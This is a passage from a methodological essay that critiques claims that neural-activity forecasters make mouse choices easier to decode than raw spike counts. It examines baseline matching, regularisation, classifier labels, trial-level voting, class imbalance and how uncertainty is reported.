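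Visual neuroscientists call a similar change "representational untangling". *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* states that in the retina and primary visual cortex, the boundaries between different objects are too nonlinear for a weighted sum to separate the objects efficiently. In inferior temporal cortex, several stages later, a linear decoder can identify the object.

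### When forecasting makes a label linear

The three-neuron example was built to work, but in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020) prove a result that covers many more cases. They split the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, train a model to predict X₂ from X₁, and then fit a linear readout to the prediction. They don't discuss neurons, but in the spike study X₁ would be the last ten bins and X₂ the next one.

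Suppose that once the label Y is known, X₁ provides no further help in predicting X₂. The best prediction is then a mixture of the average patterns for each label, weighted by how probable each label is given X₁:

E\[X₂ | X₁\] = sum over y of P(Y = y | X₁) · E\[X₂ | Y = y\]

Suppose two neurons average 0.4 and 0.1 spikes in the next bin before a left turn, and 0.1 and 0.4 before a right turn. If the recent history makes a left turn 70% likely, the best forecast is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31 for the first neuron and 0.19 for the second. The difference between these rates is 0.12, and the probability of a left turn is 0.5 + 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.7. A weighted sum of the rates therefore recovers the probability exactly, even if the probability depends on the history in a complicated way. The forecaster's Poisson loss pushes it towards this kind of average.

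The average patterns also have to be distinct enough to tell apart (linearly independent, in the proof), which is plausible for hundreds of neurons and three responses. The other condition, that the past is irrelevant to the next bin once the choice is known, does not hold, because a burst in one neuron or a change in the animal's arousal carries over from bin to bin whatever the mouse is about to do. Lee and colleagues call this condition "rarely satisfied in practice" and extend the proof to cases where it holds approximately once other hidden variables are taken into account. The forecast then mixes patterns for all those variables, and the readout has to separate the choice from the rest.

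### Too many inputs and too few labels

Usable information can't be the whole explanation, because it assumes that the readout has ideal weights. With ideal weights, the flattened counts would have done at least as well as a single bin, but on the response they did worse. The difference was small, and the two readouts were fitted by different methods, but it suggests that limited training data also mattered. Hewitt and colleagues say that V-information does not measure how many examples a probe needs.

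In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the earlier argument to take this into account. They measure how much a representation helps an observer who has seen a given number of labelled examples. As that number grows without limit, their measure approaches V-information under certain conditions. With a finite number, processing can help and extra information can hurt. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors helped less than a simple categorical model because the observer overfitted.

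The decoders in the spike study face the same difficulty. A typical Steinmetz session has about 7,000 flattened inputs and 162 labelled trials, so a decoder trained on those inputs has more than 40 weights per class for every labelled trial. (Minnick and colleagues put the flattened baseline at about 12,000 inputs, which fits their largest session.) The forecaster needs no labels, so it has far more data to learn from. The recordings last about two hours, and 70% of one session is roughly 100,000 bins.

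Averaging many neurons can make a weak signal much easier to read. Suppose 700 neurons each average 0.269 spikes per bin before a left turn and 0.231 before a right turn. The noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so one neuron identifies the turn correctly only 51.5% of the time. If the noise is independent across neurons, averaging all 700 leaves the difference between left and right at 0.038 but divides the standard deviation of the noise by √700, to about 0.019. A threshold midway between the two averages is then about one standard deviation from each, so it is right about 84% of the time.

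A linear readout of the raw counts could reach this 84% by giving every neuron the same weight, but it would have to learn those weights from labelled trials. Suppose it has 80 left and 80 right trials, with one bin from each, and sets each neuron's weight to the difference between its average counts on left and right trials. The true difference is 0.038, but the typical error in measuring it is 0.079, so most of each weight is noise and accuracy on new trials falls to about 67%. If the readout also received 6,300 equally noisy inputs unrelated to the choice, accuracy would fall to about 56%.

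A forecaster could avoid most of this loss. Because the neurons' rates rise and fall together, the best forecast for each one depends on the recent average of them all, and the forecaster can learn this from unlabelled bins. The 700 predicted rates are then highly correlated. The readout still receives 700 numbers, but nearly any set of positive weights gives the same answer, so 160 labels are enough to get back to about 84%. The forecaster has only taken an average, which is a linear operation, and the raw readout would have learned to do the same with unlimited labels.

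Lee and colleagues separate these two benefits formally. Forecasting reduces the approximation error, which is the error a linear readout would still make with unlimited labels, by doing a calculation the readout can't. Denoising reduces the estimation error, which comes from having too few labels. Under their assumptions, the number of labels needed grows with the number of classes, whereas for a readout of the raw inputs it normally grows with the number of inputs.

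Adding labelled training trials could show whether the forecaster only removes noise from the spike data or does a useful nonlinear calculation. If it only removes noise, its advantage over the flattened counts should shrink towards zero as trials are added. If it does a useful nonlinear calculation, some of the advantage should remain. Minnick and colleagues varied the number of training trials, but they report the resulting curve only for the predicted rates.

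The IBL sessions had about 460 training trials each, estimated from their 7,651 held-out trials, compared with an average of about 200 in the Steinmetz data. The gain on the response disappeared in the IBL data, which had more labels, as one would expect if the forecaster mainly removes noise. This is weak, indirect evidence, because the tasks also differ and the IBL comparison used the summed counts rather than the flattened ones.

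### Does pooling across neurons explain the gain?

Minnick and colleagues argue that single-bin counts are mostly noise, and that the summed and flattened counts add history but "ignore population structure". The forecaster combines history with the relationships between neurons, which they believe gives its output the extra information about behaviour.

This explanation is probably roughly right, but the raw readouts also pool across the population, since each takes a weighted sum over every neuron in the session. They can't learn without labels which neurons to pool, or combine neurons nonlinearly. The explanation therefore covers both denoising and computing, and doesn't establish which one produced the gain.

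They supported this with a shuffling test. They scrambled the neurons' activity in time so that the neurons no longer rose and fell together, then measured how well the trained forecaster still predicted each neuron. Across 18,881 neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual counts fell by an average of 48.4% (median 50.7%). It fell by more than a quarter in 38 of the 39 sessions.

Minnick and colleagues conclude from the shuffle that the forecaster relies on relationships between neurons, but they describe the shuffle in two ways. According to a figure caption, they shuffled the *other* neurons, which would leave the predicted neuron's own history intact. According to the main text, they shuffled each neuron's series independently. If that included the predicted neuron, the forecast would have been less accurate even if the network had never used any other neuron. Scrambled activity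 is also unlike the network's training data, which could lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to pooling.

The companion benchmark, *SpikeProphecy*, provides some separate evidence that other neurons matter. Minnick and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicted each neuron's activity from its own last ten bins, and the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.001 with held-out activity. This fits the pooling account, but makes it harder to explain why about half of the forecaster's correlation remained after the shuffle. The network may use a neuron's own history in a way the simple regression can't.

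The benchmark's linear models did poorly mostly because they overfitted, so their low scores don't show that good forecasts require nonlinear computation. A linear model that received all the neurons and only a weak penalty on large weights fitted its training data perfectly, with a correlation of 1.000, but scored −0.015 on held-out data. The regularised version mentioned earlier, with a penalty tuned for each session, did little better. In 32 of the 39 sessions the tuning chose the strongest penalty available, so an even stronger one might have worked better. A linear model that had to pool neurons into a few shared signals might also have done better, but the benchmark did not include one.

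The shuffling test measured the accuracy of the forecasts, not the decoding of behaviour, so even a flawless version would not show why the choice became easier to read. Relationships between neurons could improve the forecasts without being what improved the decoding. A more direct test would train one forecaster on each neuron's own history and another on the whole population, then fit the same readout to both sets of predicted rates. If decoding improved over raw counts only with the population forecaster, pooling would be the likely cause. Replacing that forecaster with a linear one that pools neurons would then show how much of the improvement requires more than averaging.

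## What must a raw-input baseline match to be fair?

When a readout of predicted rates beats a readout of raw counts, the gain can be attributed to forecasting only if the two readouts were otherwise alike. Minnick and colleagues, who report a gap of 4 to 6 percentage points, matched the length of history. But the readouts can also differ in the number of features, the regularisation, the label each classifier learns, the unlabelled data behind each method and the family of functions each can represent. Any of these differences could create or hide a gap of that size.

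### History and the number of features

A raw readout with too little history makes the model look better than it is. For stimulus side, comparing the model only with single bins would have more than tripled its apparent gain.

If a model also uses later activity, the baseline needs that activity too. LFADS, a network that infers smooth firing rates from noisy spikes, normally estimates the rate at each moment from the whole trial, so a raw decoder that stops at the current bin would have less input than LFADS. Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021) set up a standard test for such models in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes two of the benchmark's scores. Co-smoothing measures how much better a model predicts the activity of held-out neurons than their average firing rates would. The other score is the share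 of variation in behaviour, such as hand velocity, that a decoder can explain from the model's output. This second score ranks models against one another, but it doesn't show whether any of them predicts behaviour better than the spikes do unless someone decodes the spikes in the same way.

Adding history usually adds features, so a baseline that matches the forecaster's history may no longer match its number of features. The flattened baseline has the forecaster's full history but ten times as many inputs as there are predicted rates. A smaller readout would give each neuron one weight and each of the ten bins one weight, then multiply the two. For 700 neurons, that is 710 weights per class instead of 7,000. Like the flattened readout, it can reproduce the single-bin and summed readouts or a weighting between them. This would suit the Steinmetz data, where the best length of history differed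 between the response and stimulus side.

*Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies reduced-rank regression, a method of this general kind, to the IBL collection that Minnick and colleagues also used. Its ordinary linear models have about 40,000 to 70,000 parameters on average, and its reduced-rank models have 1,000 to 20,000. Both receive all 100 bins of a two-second trial. The paper compares them with NEDS, a Transformer that learns to predict behaviour from neural activity and the reverse. When trained on one session at a time, NEDS predicted choice, wheel speed and whisker motion better than both linear methods did, but not the block (the side where the pattern is currently more likely to appear).

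The history in that comparison is well matched, but NEDS is trained on behavioural labels, so its lead isn't evidence that forecasting spikes makes choices easier to decode. The result is also in some doubt. In *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining*, Lachi, Arora and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the NEDS paper, report that they could not reproduce the original NEDS results from the public code.

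The mismatch in the number of features is much larger for NeuroLens, the model that beat raw spikes on a two-choice task. Lyu and colleagues average its 192 internal values over the 120 bins of a trial, so the choice readout receives 192 inputs. For the raw baseline, they concatenate the bins. With 159 to 498 neurons per session, that readout receives roughly 19,000 to 60,000 inputs and is fitted to about 256 training trials. Averaging the raw counts in the same way would have reduced this to 159 to 498 inputs. Without that baseline, some of NeuroLens's advantage over raw spikes could come from the averaging. Their comparison between NeuroLens and the Neural Data Transformer is fairer because both models have 192 internal values and the researchers average both.

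A baseline with the same number of inputs can still be a poor match. The summed baseline has one input per neuron, as the predicted rates do, but the forecaster computes all of its rates from a hidden state of 256 numbers. A session's 700 rates therefore vary in fewer independent ways than 700 counts do, so a readout from the rates is easier to fit with few trials.

### Regularisation

The same penalty can restrain two readouts to very different degrees because its effect depends on the scale of the inputs. A neuron's spike count often changes by 1 from bin to bin, while its predicted rate might change by only 0.04, say from 0.23 to 0.27. The weight on the rate must then be 25 times as large to change the class score by the same amount. A ridge penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so the penalty on that weight would be 625 times as large.

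Researchers can avoid this by rescaling every input to the same variance and choosing the penalty separately for each readout. Lyu and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the training data and scoring on the rest. Minnick and colleagues report neither step, and a mismatch could have helped either side. A heavier penalty on the predicted rates could have stopped the readout from using them fully or protected it from overfitting.

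They also used logistic regression for the single-bin counts, the summed counts and the predicted rates, but it was too slow for the flattened counts. For those they used a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares. The 4.4-point gain over the flattened counts in decoding the response therefore reflects a change of classifier as well as input. Running the ridge classifier on the predicted rates would separate the two effects.

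### The label each classifier learns

In an earlier version of their analysis, Minnick and colleagues found that the gain on stimulus side disappeared in the matched-context comparison. They later traced this to a difference in the classifiers. They had trained the raw baselines directly on the three side classes, but for the forecaster they had trained a classifier on the 16 contrast combinations and converted its answer to a side.

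The conversion loses accuracy because the most probable combination need not belong to the most probable side. Each side of the screen can have one of four contrasts, so six of the 16 combinations are stronger on the left, six are stronger on the right and four are equal. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities on one trial:

| Combinations | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern on either side | 0.22 | 0.22 |
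| Three other equal pairs | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Six pairs stronger on the left | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Six pairs stronger on the right | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The most probable single combination is "no pattern", so the converted answer is that neither side was stronger. But the combinations in which the left is stronger have the highest total probability, 0.42 against 0.34 for equal contrast, so a classifier trained on sides would probably have chosen the left.

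The 16-class classifier also has less data to learn each class from. In a session with 162 training trials, about 42 would show no pattern, leaving an average of 8 trials for each of the other 15 combinations.

When both inputs had a direct three-class classifier, the predicted rates scored 4.6 to 5.6 points higher. The earlier mismatch had hidden a difference about as large as the claimed effect. The contradictory sentence in the paper's deployment passage probably also comes from the earlier analysis.

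This mistake put the forecaster at a disadvantage, so its developers had a reason to look for it. A mismatch that favoured the forecaster might have been harder to notice.

The weight given to each class also matters. With ordinary training on the 16 combinations, one Mamba run reached 38.3% accuracy, against 35.4% for the summed counts. When Minnick and colleagues retrained both classifiers so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones, the accuracies became 35.3% and 35.5%. Mamba's lead in balanced accuracy barely changed, going from 1.8 to 1.9 points.

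### Exposure to unlabelled data

The forecaster is trained on hours of unlabelled spikes, while the raw readouts are trained only on labelled trials. That is partly the point of the method, since unlabelled recordings are much easier to collect. But the forecaster's advantage could come from using the extra data at all, rather than from forecasting in particular.

Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of extra unlabelled data by training one copy of NeuroLens on the target day alone and another on 39 earlier days first. Both copies had the same architecture and labelled trials. Over five test sessions, average choice accuracy rose from 69% to 73%, and average R² for movement rose from 0.38 to 0.45. Movement decoding improved in every session. Choice decoding improved in four sessions but fell from 83% to 61% in the fifth, so the average gain for choice is uncertain.

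In the spike-forecasting study, the unlabelled data probably included many of the readout's test trials, because the study split the forecaster's data by time but the readout's trials at random. If trials are spread evenly through the recordings, the forecaster trained on about 1,400 of the 1,994 test trials. About 300 more fall in the forecaster's validation data, and only about 300, or eight per session, fall in its test data.

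The forecaster never received the choices in those trials, so it could not have memorised them, but it could have memorised some of the spikes. Training adjusts the forecaster so that its output for a given half second resembles the bin that followed. On a trial used in training, the predicted rates could therefore contain traces of the next bin's spikes, which are missing from the flattened counts. The data-processing inequality would then no longer apply in the simple form given earlier, which assumes the forecaster is a fixed function of the last ten bins.

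The effect is probably small. The training data contain about 2.7 billion counts (39 sessions of 100,000 bins and 700 neurons), and the network has about 2 million parameters, so it can't store much of the noise. Still, the gain over single bins is only 3.6 points, and nobody has measured how much of it depends on this exposure. Scoring only the 300 trials in the last part of the sessions would give a rough check, with a standard error of about 2.5 points at 75% accuracy. Retraining the forecaster without any of the held-out trials would be better.

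All 39 evaluation sessions were also training sessions, which is a larger problem for practical use. The forecaster had already learned from long recordings of the same neurons before anyone fitted a readout. In a new session, it would have to apply input weights learned from unrelated neurons. Minnick and colleagues propose calibrating only the readout, but they have not tested this on a session excluded from the forecaster's training.

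*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter splits. It pretrains models on 126 IBL mice and tests them on 13 others. Within each test session, the first 40% of trials are used to train the decoder, the next 20% for validation and the last 40% for testing. This keeps neighbouring trials from being divided between training and testing, and it resembles how someone would use a brain-computer interface. The pretrained behaviour decoders still must learn some parameters for each new set of neurons.

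The time-ordered split makes prediction harder, because the electrodes can drift and the brain's activity changes during a session. Andre and colleagues found this split too hard for predicting neural activity, so they alternated five-minute blocks for that task instead.

Their linear decoder identified the choice with a balanced accuracy of 61.4%. The summed counts in the spike-forecasting study scored 85.2% on a closely related IBL task. The two studies also differ in brain areas, time windows and metric, so the split may explain only part of this 24-point gap. But a gap this large between two raw baselines means researchers can't use a baseline from another paper, even one on a closely related task.

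### The probe's function family

Minnick and colleagues fit a linear readout to both inputs, which is a fair comparison for the claim that predicted rates are easier to read *linearly*. But a linear readout of the raw input is too weak a baseline for their broader claim, that the rates "carry behavioral information" beyond the raw baselines. The forecaster applies a nonlinear network to the spikes before the linear readout, a step the raw baseline lacks. They describe the flattened baseline as having "strictly more capacity than the forecaster". It has more inputs than the forecaster has outputs, but it can only compute weighted sums of those inputs.

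Two recent comparisons show how much the choice of raw decoder can matter. The MLP in the table is a small feed-forward network, and the GRU is a recurrent one that processes the bins in order. Both learn directly from one session's spikes and labels.

| Decoder | Mouse choice, balanced accuracy (Andre and colleagues) | Monkey reaching, R² (Lachi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one session | 61.4% | 0.68 |
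| MLP, one session | 63.6% | 0.90 |
| GRU, one session | 64.4% | 0.91 |
| Best model pretrained on many sessions | 68.9% | 0.90 |

On reaching, the best pretrained model scores 0.22 higher than the linear baseline, but a GRU trained on one session closes the whole gap. The GRU also beat the pretrained models on the two other movement tasks that Lachi and colleagues tested. Tuning favoured the GRU, since Lachi and colleagues tried 100 settings for it on each of 23 sessions and gave the pretrained models one fixed setting. Even so, anyone who had tested only the linear decoder would have wrongly attributed the gain to pretraining.

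For choice, nonlinear decoding helps less and pretraining helps more. NDT-Stitch is a closer parallel to the spike forecaster than POYO+, the best model in the table, because POYO+ learned from behavioural labels in other mice. NDT-Stitch pretrains without labels, by filling in hidden stretches of neural activity, and then learns the choice from labelled trials in the new session. It scored 67.4%, which is 6.0 points above the linear decoder but only 3.0 above the GRU, so about half of its gain disappears when the raw decoder is nonlinear too. A 3-point loss on the Steinmetz response would remove most of the forecaster's 3.6-point lead over single bins. This is only a guess, because a nonlinear decoder might overfit badly with 162 training trials.

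### Information that does not come from the spikes

Some models of neural activity also receive other inputs. The raw baseline must then receive those inputs too, or the model may get credit for the information they contain.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) studied monkeys that judged which way a field of dots was moving. Firing rates in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), when averaged over trials, seem to ramp up or down as the animal decides. Latimer and colleagues fitted two models to single trials, one in which the firing rate drifts gradually and one in which it jumps once to a new level. The jump model was the better fit for about three-quarters of the choice-selective neurons, and the inferred jumps carried more information about the monkey's choice than the spike counts did.

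The researchers fitted both models without using the choices, but they did supply the motion coherence (the strength and direction of the dots' movement), which is itself a good predictor of choice. For a fair comparison, they would have to give the spike-count decoder the coherence too, or compare trials of equal coherence.

In a comment, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues dispute that LIP neurons jump in this way. They argue that when monkeys can answer as soon as they are ready, firing on slow trials does not stay neutral until the end. When the evidence arrives as a sequence of shapes, the neurons respond to each shape in a graded way. Shadlen and colleagues also object that accuracy in the original experiment barely changed with viewing time, which makes it hard to know how long the monkeys were accumulating evidence.

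The result on choice information could hold despite this criticism. A model that combines spikes over a trial can suppress noise and predict the choice better than a simple count, even if it describes the neurons incorrectly. Better decoding is therefore weak evidence that the neurons jump.

Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, tested forecasts more directly. Two monkeys chose between items worth one to five drops of juice while electrodes recorded an average of 28 neurons per session in orbitofrontal cortex, an area that carries signals about value. The researchers trained a Transformer decoder to predict the choice from the first part of each trial's neural activity. They then added a second network that forecast the rest of the activity, with or without information about which items the monkey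 had seen.

Without the item information, adding forecasts did not help the decoder on held-out trials. It did slightly worse with them, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08 with 80% of trials used for training). Removing the forecasts from the trained decoder changed almost nothing. With the item information, accuracy was clearly higher, and the decoder could predict the choice from much less of the trial.

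That improvement may come more from the items than from the forecasts. When two items differed by two drops or more, the monkeys nearly always took the larger reward, so the items' identities alone would predict many choices. Rouse and colleagues argue that item information does not make the task trivial, because many pairs have equal value. But a monkey might prefer one of two items that give the same reward, and a decoder could learn that preference without any neural data. Rouse and colleagues did not train a decoder on item identities alone, or on identities and recorded activity without forecasts. When they removed the forecasts from a decoder trained with them, the accuracy of its early predictions fell to near chance, but a decoder trained without forecasts could have learned to use the items directly.

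Rouse and colleagues compared forecasts with a nonlinear decoder of the recorded spikes, a kind of baseline the mouse study lacked, and found no gain from forecasting alone. Other differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results. Rouse and colleagues could pool 28 neurons per session, while the mouse study had hundreds. Their network also forecast up to several hundred milliseconds ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, so errors could build up.

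### Controls missing from the spike-forecasting study

Four further baselines would help to explain the gain on the Steinmetz recordings. Each gives the raw counts one advantage that the forecaster had.

| Baseline | What it adds to the raw counts | Likely source of the gain if it reaches about 76% on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother with adjustable width | A better weighting of recent bins | Averaging over time |
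| Low-rank compression of all the session's spikes | Pooling across neurons, learned without labels | Linear noise removal |
| Untrained forecaster | The same network with random weights | The architecture, without any learning |
| Nonlinear decoder on flattened counts | Nonlinear computation, learned from labels | Computation that labelled trials could also teach |

The summed baseline already smooths the data crudely by giving ten bins equal weight. A better baseline would give older bins less weight, with the rate of decay fitted on the training trials. It would smooth each neuron separately, so if it matched the probe on the model's predictions, relationships between neurons would not be needed to explain the result.

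The standard tool for low-rank compression is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of neurons that vary most. It needs no labels, so the researchers could fit it to the same unlabelled bins that the forecaster used and give the readout perhaps 20 or 50 components instead of 700 counts. In the earlier example of 700 weakly informative neurons that rise and fall together, PCA could find the useful average from unlabelled data alone. This is probably the most informative of the four baselines, because it both matches the forecaster's unlabelled data and reduces the number of features. However, the patterns that vary most may reflect arousal or movement, so PCA could lose a choice signal in a few neurons.

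Probing an untrained forecaster, a control also used with language models, would test whether training matters. A network with random weights still mixes ten bins from every neuron, applies nonlinear functions and compresses the result to 256 numbers, and a linear readout can sometimes decode well from that mixture. If the untrained network did no better than the raw counts, the trained network's gain over them would come from training on spikes, but the result would not show how much of the gain came from noise removal and how much from nonlinear computation.

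If a nonlinear decoder on the flattened counts did worse than the probe on the predicted rates, the result would also be ambiguous, because the decoder might have had too few labels or been badly tuned. Varying the number of labelled trials, as proposed earlier for the linear readout, would help here too.

None of these baselines requires new recordings, and all of them could run on the same held-out trials as the original comparison.

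## What does a trial-level vote measure?

The scoring method can determine whether even a well-matched baseline wins or loses. The main results of the spike-forecasting study use trial votes, which assign each trial the class predicted in most of its bins. For the Steinmetz response, the readout of the predicted rates was correct in 59.3% of bins and, after voting, in 75.7% of trials. Voting raised the score by about 16 points with the same forecaster and readout.

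### How errors combine

Suppose a trial has 11 bins, the mouse can turn left or right, and the readout is right in 60% of bins. The vote is right if at least six bins are. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

P(vote correct) = sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(11−k) = 0.753

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bins are right. But if the bins of a trial are always right or wrong together, the vote only repeats what any single bin would have given, and accuracy stays at 60%.

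| Bins right | Pattern of errors | Trials right after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Independent | 75.3% |
| 60% | All bins in a trial agree | 60.0% |
| 55% | Independent | 63.3% |
| 60% | 90% of bins right in half the trials, 30% in the rest | 53.9% |

A readout with 55% of its bins right can therefore be more accurate after voting than one with 60%, if its errors are independent and the other's are not. In the last row, voting lowers accuracy. It makes the easy trials almost certain to be right, but it also makes the hard trials, where most bins are wrong, almost certain to be wrong.

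Real recordings fall between these cases. The IBL trials average about 60 bins, and the summed counts gave the right response in 62.9% of bins. If errors were independent, a vote over 60 such bins would be right about 98% of the time. Minnick and colleagues report 85.2%, roughly what 15 independent bins would give. For example, a readout would fit both the 62.9% and the 85.2% if it were right in 70% of bins on 85% of trials, but in only 25% of bins on the other 15%.

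With more than two classes, the vote is correct if the readout picks the correct class in more bins than any other class, even if that is less than half of them. A readout of the 16 contrast combinations can therefore be right in 28% of bins and 38% of trials.

### A vote already integrates over time

Voting lets even the single-bin baseline draw on the whole trial, as noted earlier. If the researchers averaged that readout's class scores instead of counting its answers, the result would be the same as applying the readout once to the trial's average counts:

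average of (Wx(t) + b) = W · (average of x(t)) + b

Voting is a cruder version of this, because it reduces each bin's scores to a single answer before combining them. In a "matched-context" comparison, each bin's answer is based on half a second of history, but the vote combines answers from many bins and so can draw on more of the trial. A useful extra baseline would fit one readout to each trial's total counts, without voting.

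The single-bin readout was already ahead before the vote, with 57.6% of bins right against 55.5% for the summed counts and 54.1% for the flattened ones. Integration by voting therefore can't be the main reason this readout was the strongest raw baseline for the response with so little history, though it helps explain it. Voting helped the flattened counts more, cutting the single-bin lead over them from 3.5 points to 0.8.

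Voting helped the single-bin readout much less on stimulus side, raising its accuracy only from 47.1% to 49.8%, while accuracy with summed counts rose from 49.1% to 60.5%. This may be because the response to a pattern is brief. If it lasted two bins, only two of the single-bin readout's answers could use it directly, and the answers from the other bins would outvote them. A ten-bin window would include some of those spikes for 11 bins. Movement-related activity probably lasts longer, so more single bins would be informative about the response.

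The vote also mixes activity from before and after the mouse starts to move. Steinmetz and colleagues found that when mice turned the wheel, they started within 400 milliseconds of the pattern's appearance about 65% of the time. That is eight bins, so on a longer trial many votes would come from activity during or after the turn. The movement quickly reveals the response, since a decoder that used only wheel speed went from 47.7% accuracy 50 milliseconds before movement began to 94.6% accuracy 50 milliseconds after. A high trial vote for the response is therefore weak evidence that the mouse's choice could be decoded before it moved.

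Decoding separately at each moment avoids this problem. Suzuki, Joho and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, recorded mice that touched the left or right of a screen, and fitted a linear classifier at each time point relative to the touch. In the three mice with prefrontal recordings, accuracy rose above chance before the touch and peaked near it. However, each classifier used activity averaged over a one-second window centred on its time point, so the estimates just before the touch include some activity from after it.

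A vote over all the bins would come too late for a device that has to respond during a trial. The device could use a running vote, but the vote's accuracy would start near the bin-level figure. At the bin level, the forecaster's lead over single-bin counts was 1.7 points (59.3% against 57.6%), about half its lead in the trial-level vote.

### When the metric changes the winner

Sometimes one input gave more correct bins while the other gave more correct trials, as in these four comparisons.

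| Dataset and target | Input | Bins right | Trials right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinmetz, 16 contrast combinations | Summed counts | **28.6%** | 35.5% |
| | Predicted rates | 27.9% | **37.6%** |
| IBL, stimulus side | Summed counts | **49.9%** | 67.1% |
| | Predicted rates | 49.5% | **69.2%** |
| IBL, 16 contrast combinations | Summed counts | 54.5% | **59.9%** |
| | Predicted rates | **55.5%** | 59.8% |
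| Steinmetz, response | Summed counts | **55.5%** | 69.6% |
| | Flattened counts | 54.1% | **71.3%** |

For example, suppose two readouts each classify the same two trials of 11 bins, with two possible classes. The first readout is right in all 11 bins of one trial and 5 of the other, while the second is right in 7 bins of each. The first has more correct bins (16 against 14), but a majority vote classifies only one trial correctly with the first readout and both with the second. Correct bins beyond the six needed for a majority don't change a trial's result.

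Trial length can also reverse the ranking of two inputs. In an average over all bins, a three-second trial counts three times as much as a one-second trial, but in a trial-level vote all trials count equally. An input that does better on short trials could therefore score lower per bin but higher by trial-level vote. This might matter in the IBL task, where mice have up to 60 seconds to respond.

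On the Steinmetz response, the flattened counts gained 17.2 points from the vote and the single bins gained 14.5. Overlap between windows doesn't explain this difference, because it should have the opposite effect. Neighbouring ten-bin windows share nine bins, so a readout that uses them should tend to repeat its mistakes and benefit less from voting. It isn't possible to say why one input benefits more than another without the predictions for individual bins.

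In most of the reversals that involve the forecaster, its predicted rates lead at trial vote, the score its developers emphasise. The exception is contrast in the IBL data, where the predicted rates led by 1.0 point per bin but trailed by 0.1 at trial vote. The developers report both metrics, and the predicted rates lead on both for the main Steinmetz targets. Stimulus side was the only IBL target on which the predicted rates led at trial vote, and they did not lead on it per bin.

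### Unequal classes

A vote can increase a readout's bias toward the most common class. Suppose 60% of turns are to the left, and a neuron fires in 30% of bins before a left turn and 40% before a right turn. If it fires in a bin, the probability of a right turn is 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.47. If it doesn't fire, the probability is 0.36. Left is more likely in both cases, so the readout predicts left in every bin and the vote is always left, which is correct for 60% of turns. Counting the neuron's spikes over 60 independent bins would classify about 80% of turns correctly.

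Among the 16 contrast combinations, the most common class is "no pattern", with 26.1% of the held-out trials. Class-balanced training reduces its influence by multiplying each trial's penalty by N / (K · n), where N is the number of training trials, K the number of classes and n the number of trials in the trial's class. In a session with 162 training trials, about 42 would be no-pattern trials, and each would get a weight of 0.24. A trial from a class with eight examples would get 1.27.

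This correction removed the forecaster's 2.9-point lead over the summed counts in ordinary accuracy but left it 1.9 points ahead in balanced accuracy. The two tied in ordinary accuracy because the forecaster was better at telling contrasts apart but worse at recognising the blank screen. The published scores imply that the readout of the predicted rates recognised about 88% of no-pattern trials before the correction and 72% after it, while the readout of the summed counts went from 82% to 80%. On trials with a pattern, the forecaster's lead grew from 1.8 to 2.7 points.

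Minnick and colleagues conclude that most of the original lead came from recognising no-pattern trials. By the same calculation, that share is a little over half, about 1.6 of the 2.9 points. They also list a balanced accuracy of 1.6% for a classifier that always answers "no pattern". By the usual definition it should be 6.25%, since that classifier gets one class of 16 entirely right and the others entirely wrong. The 1.6% looks like 26.1% divided by 16. The low figure makes both inputs look further above chance than they are, but doesn't affect the comparison between them.

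For the response, they say that class imbalance does not affect the results, but they don't report how many trials were left, right and no-go. A rough estimate is possible from Steinmetz and colleagues, whose mice failed to turn the wheel on 10% of trials with a single high-contrast pattern, 30% with a single low-contrast one and 14% with two competing patterns. If the mice held still on 15 to 20% of all trials with a pattern and on every trial without one, about 40% of all trials would be no-go. If they held still on only half of the trials without a pattern, the share would be about 25%, leaving 37 or 38% each for left and right if the two were equally common.

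So a classifier that always gave the most common response would probably be right 35 to 40% of the time. The forecaster's 75.7% would then be about twice this baseline, rather than 2.3 times chance as the abstract reports. Individual sessions may be less balanced, since some mice favour one side and Steinmetz and colleagues required only 12 trials of each type. A readout fitted to one session can learn that mouse's preference.

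Unequal class sizes don't by themselves favor either input, because both readouts have the same labels. But the overall score doesn't show which class the gain came from. Separate scores for left, right and no-go would help test the earlier suggestion that the predicted rates are mainly better at detecting movement. Suzuki and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their left–right decoder by using balanced accuracy to correct for any preference the mice had for one side.

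### How uncertain are the scores?

The abstract gives the response score as 75.7 ± 0.2%, where 0.2 is the standard error over the forecaster's three training runs (75.1%, 75.9% and 76.0%). That value matches a formula that divides by the number of runs, n, instead of the n − 1 usual for small samples. Dividing by n − 1 gives standard errors of 0.3 for the response and 0.8 for stimulus side, compared with the paper's 0.2 and 0.6. With only three runs, a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either way, which is ±1.2 points for the response and ±3.4 for side.

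This describes how much the score would change if someone retrained the forecaster and tested it on the same trials. It leaves out the luck of which trials were in the test set. For an accuracy p on n independent trials, that standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.757 × 0.243 / 1,994) = 0.0096

or about 1 percentage point, several times larger than the reported figure. The paper compares the ±0.2 with the gain of 4 to 6 points as a sign of robustness, but the larger source of error is missing from that comparison.

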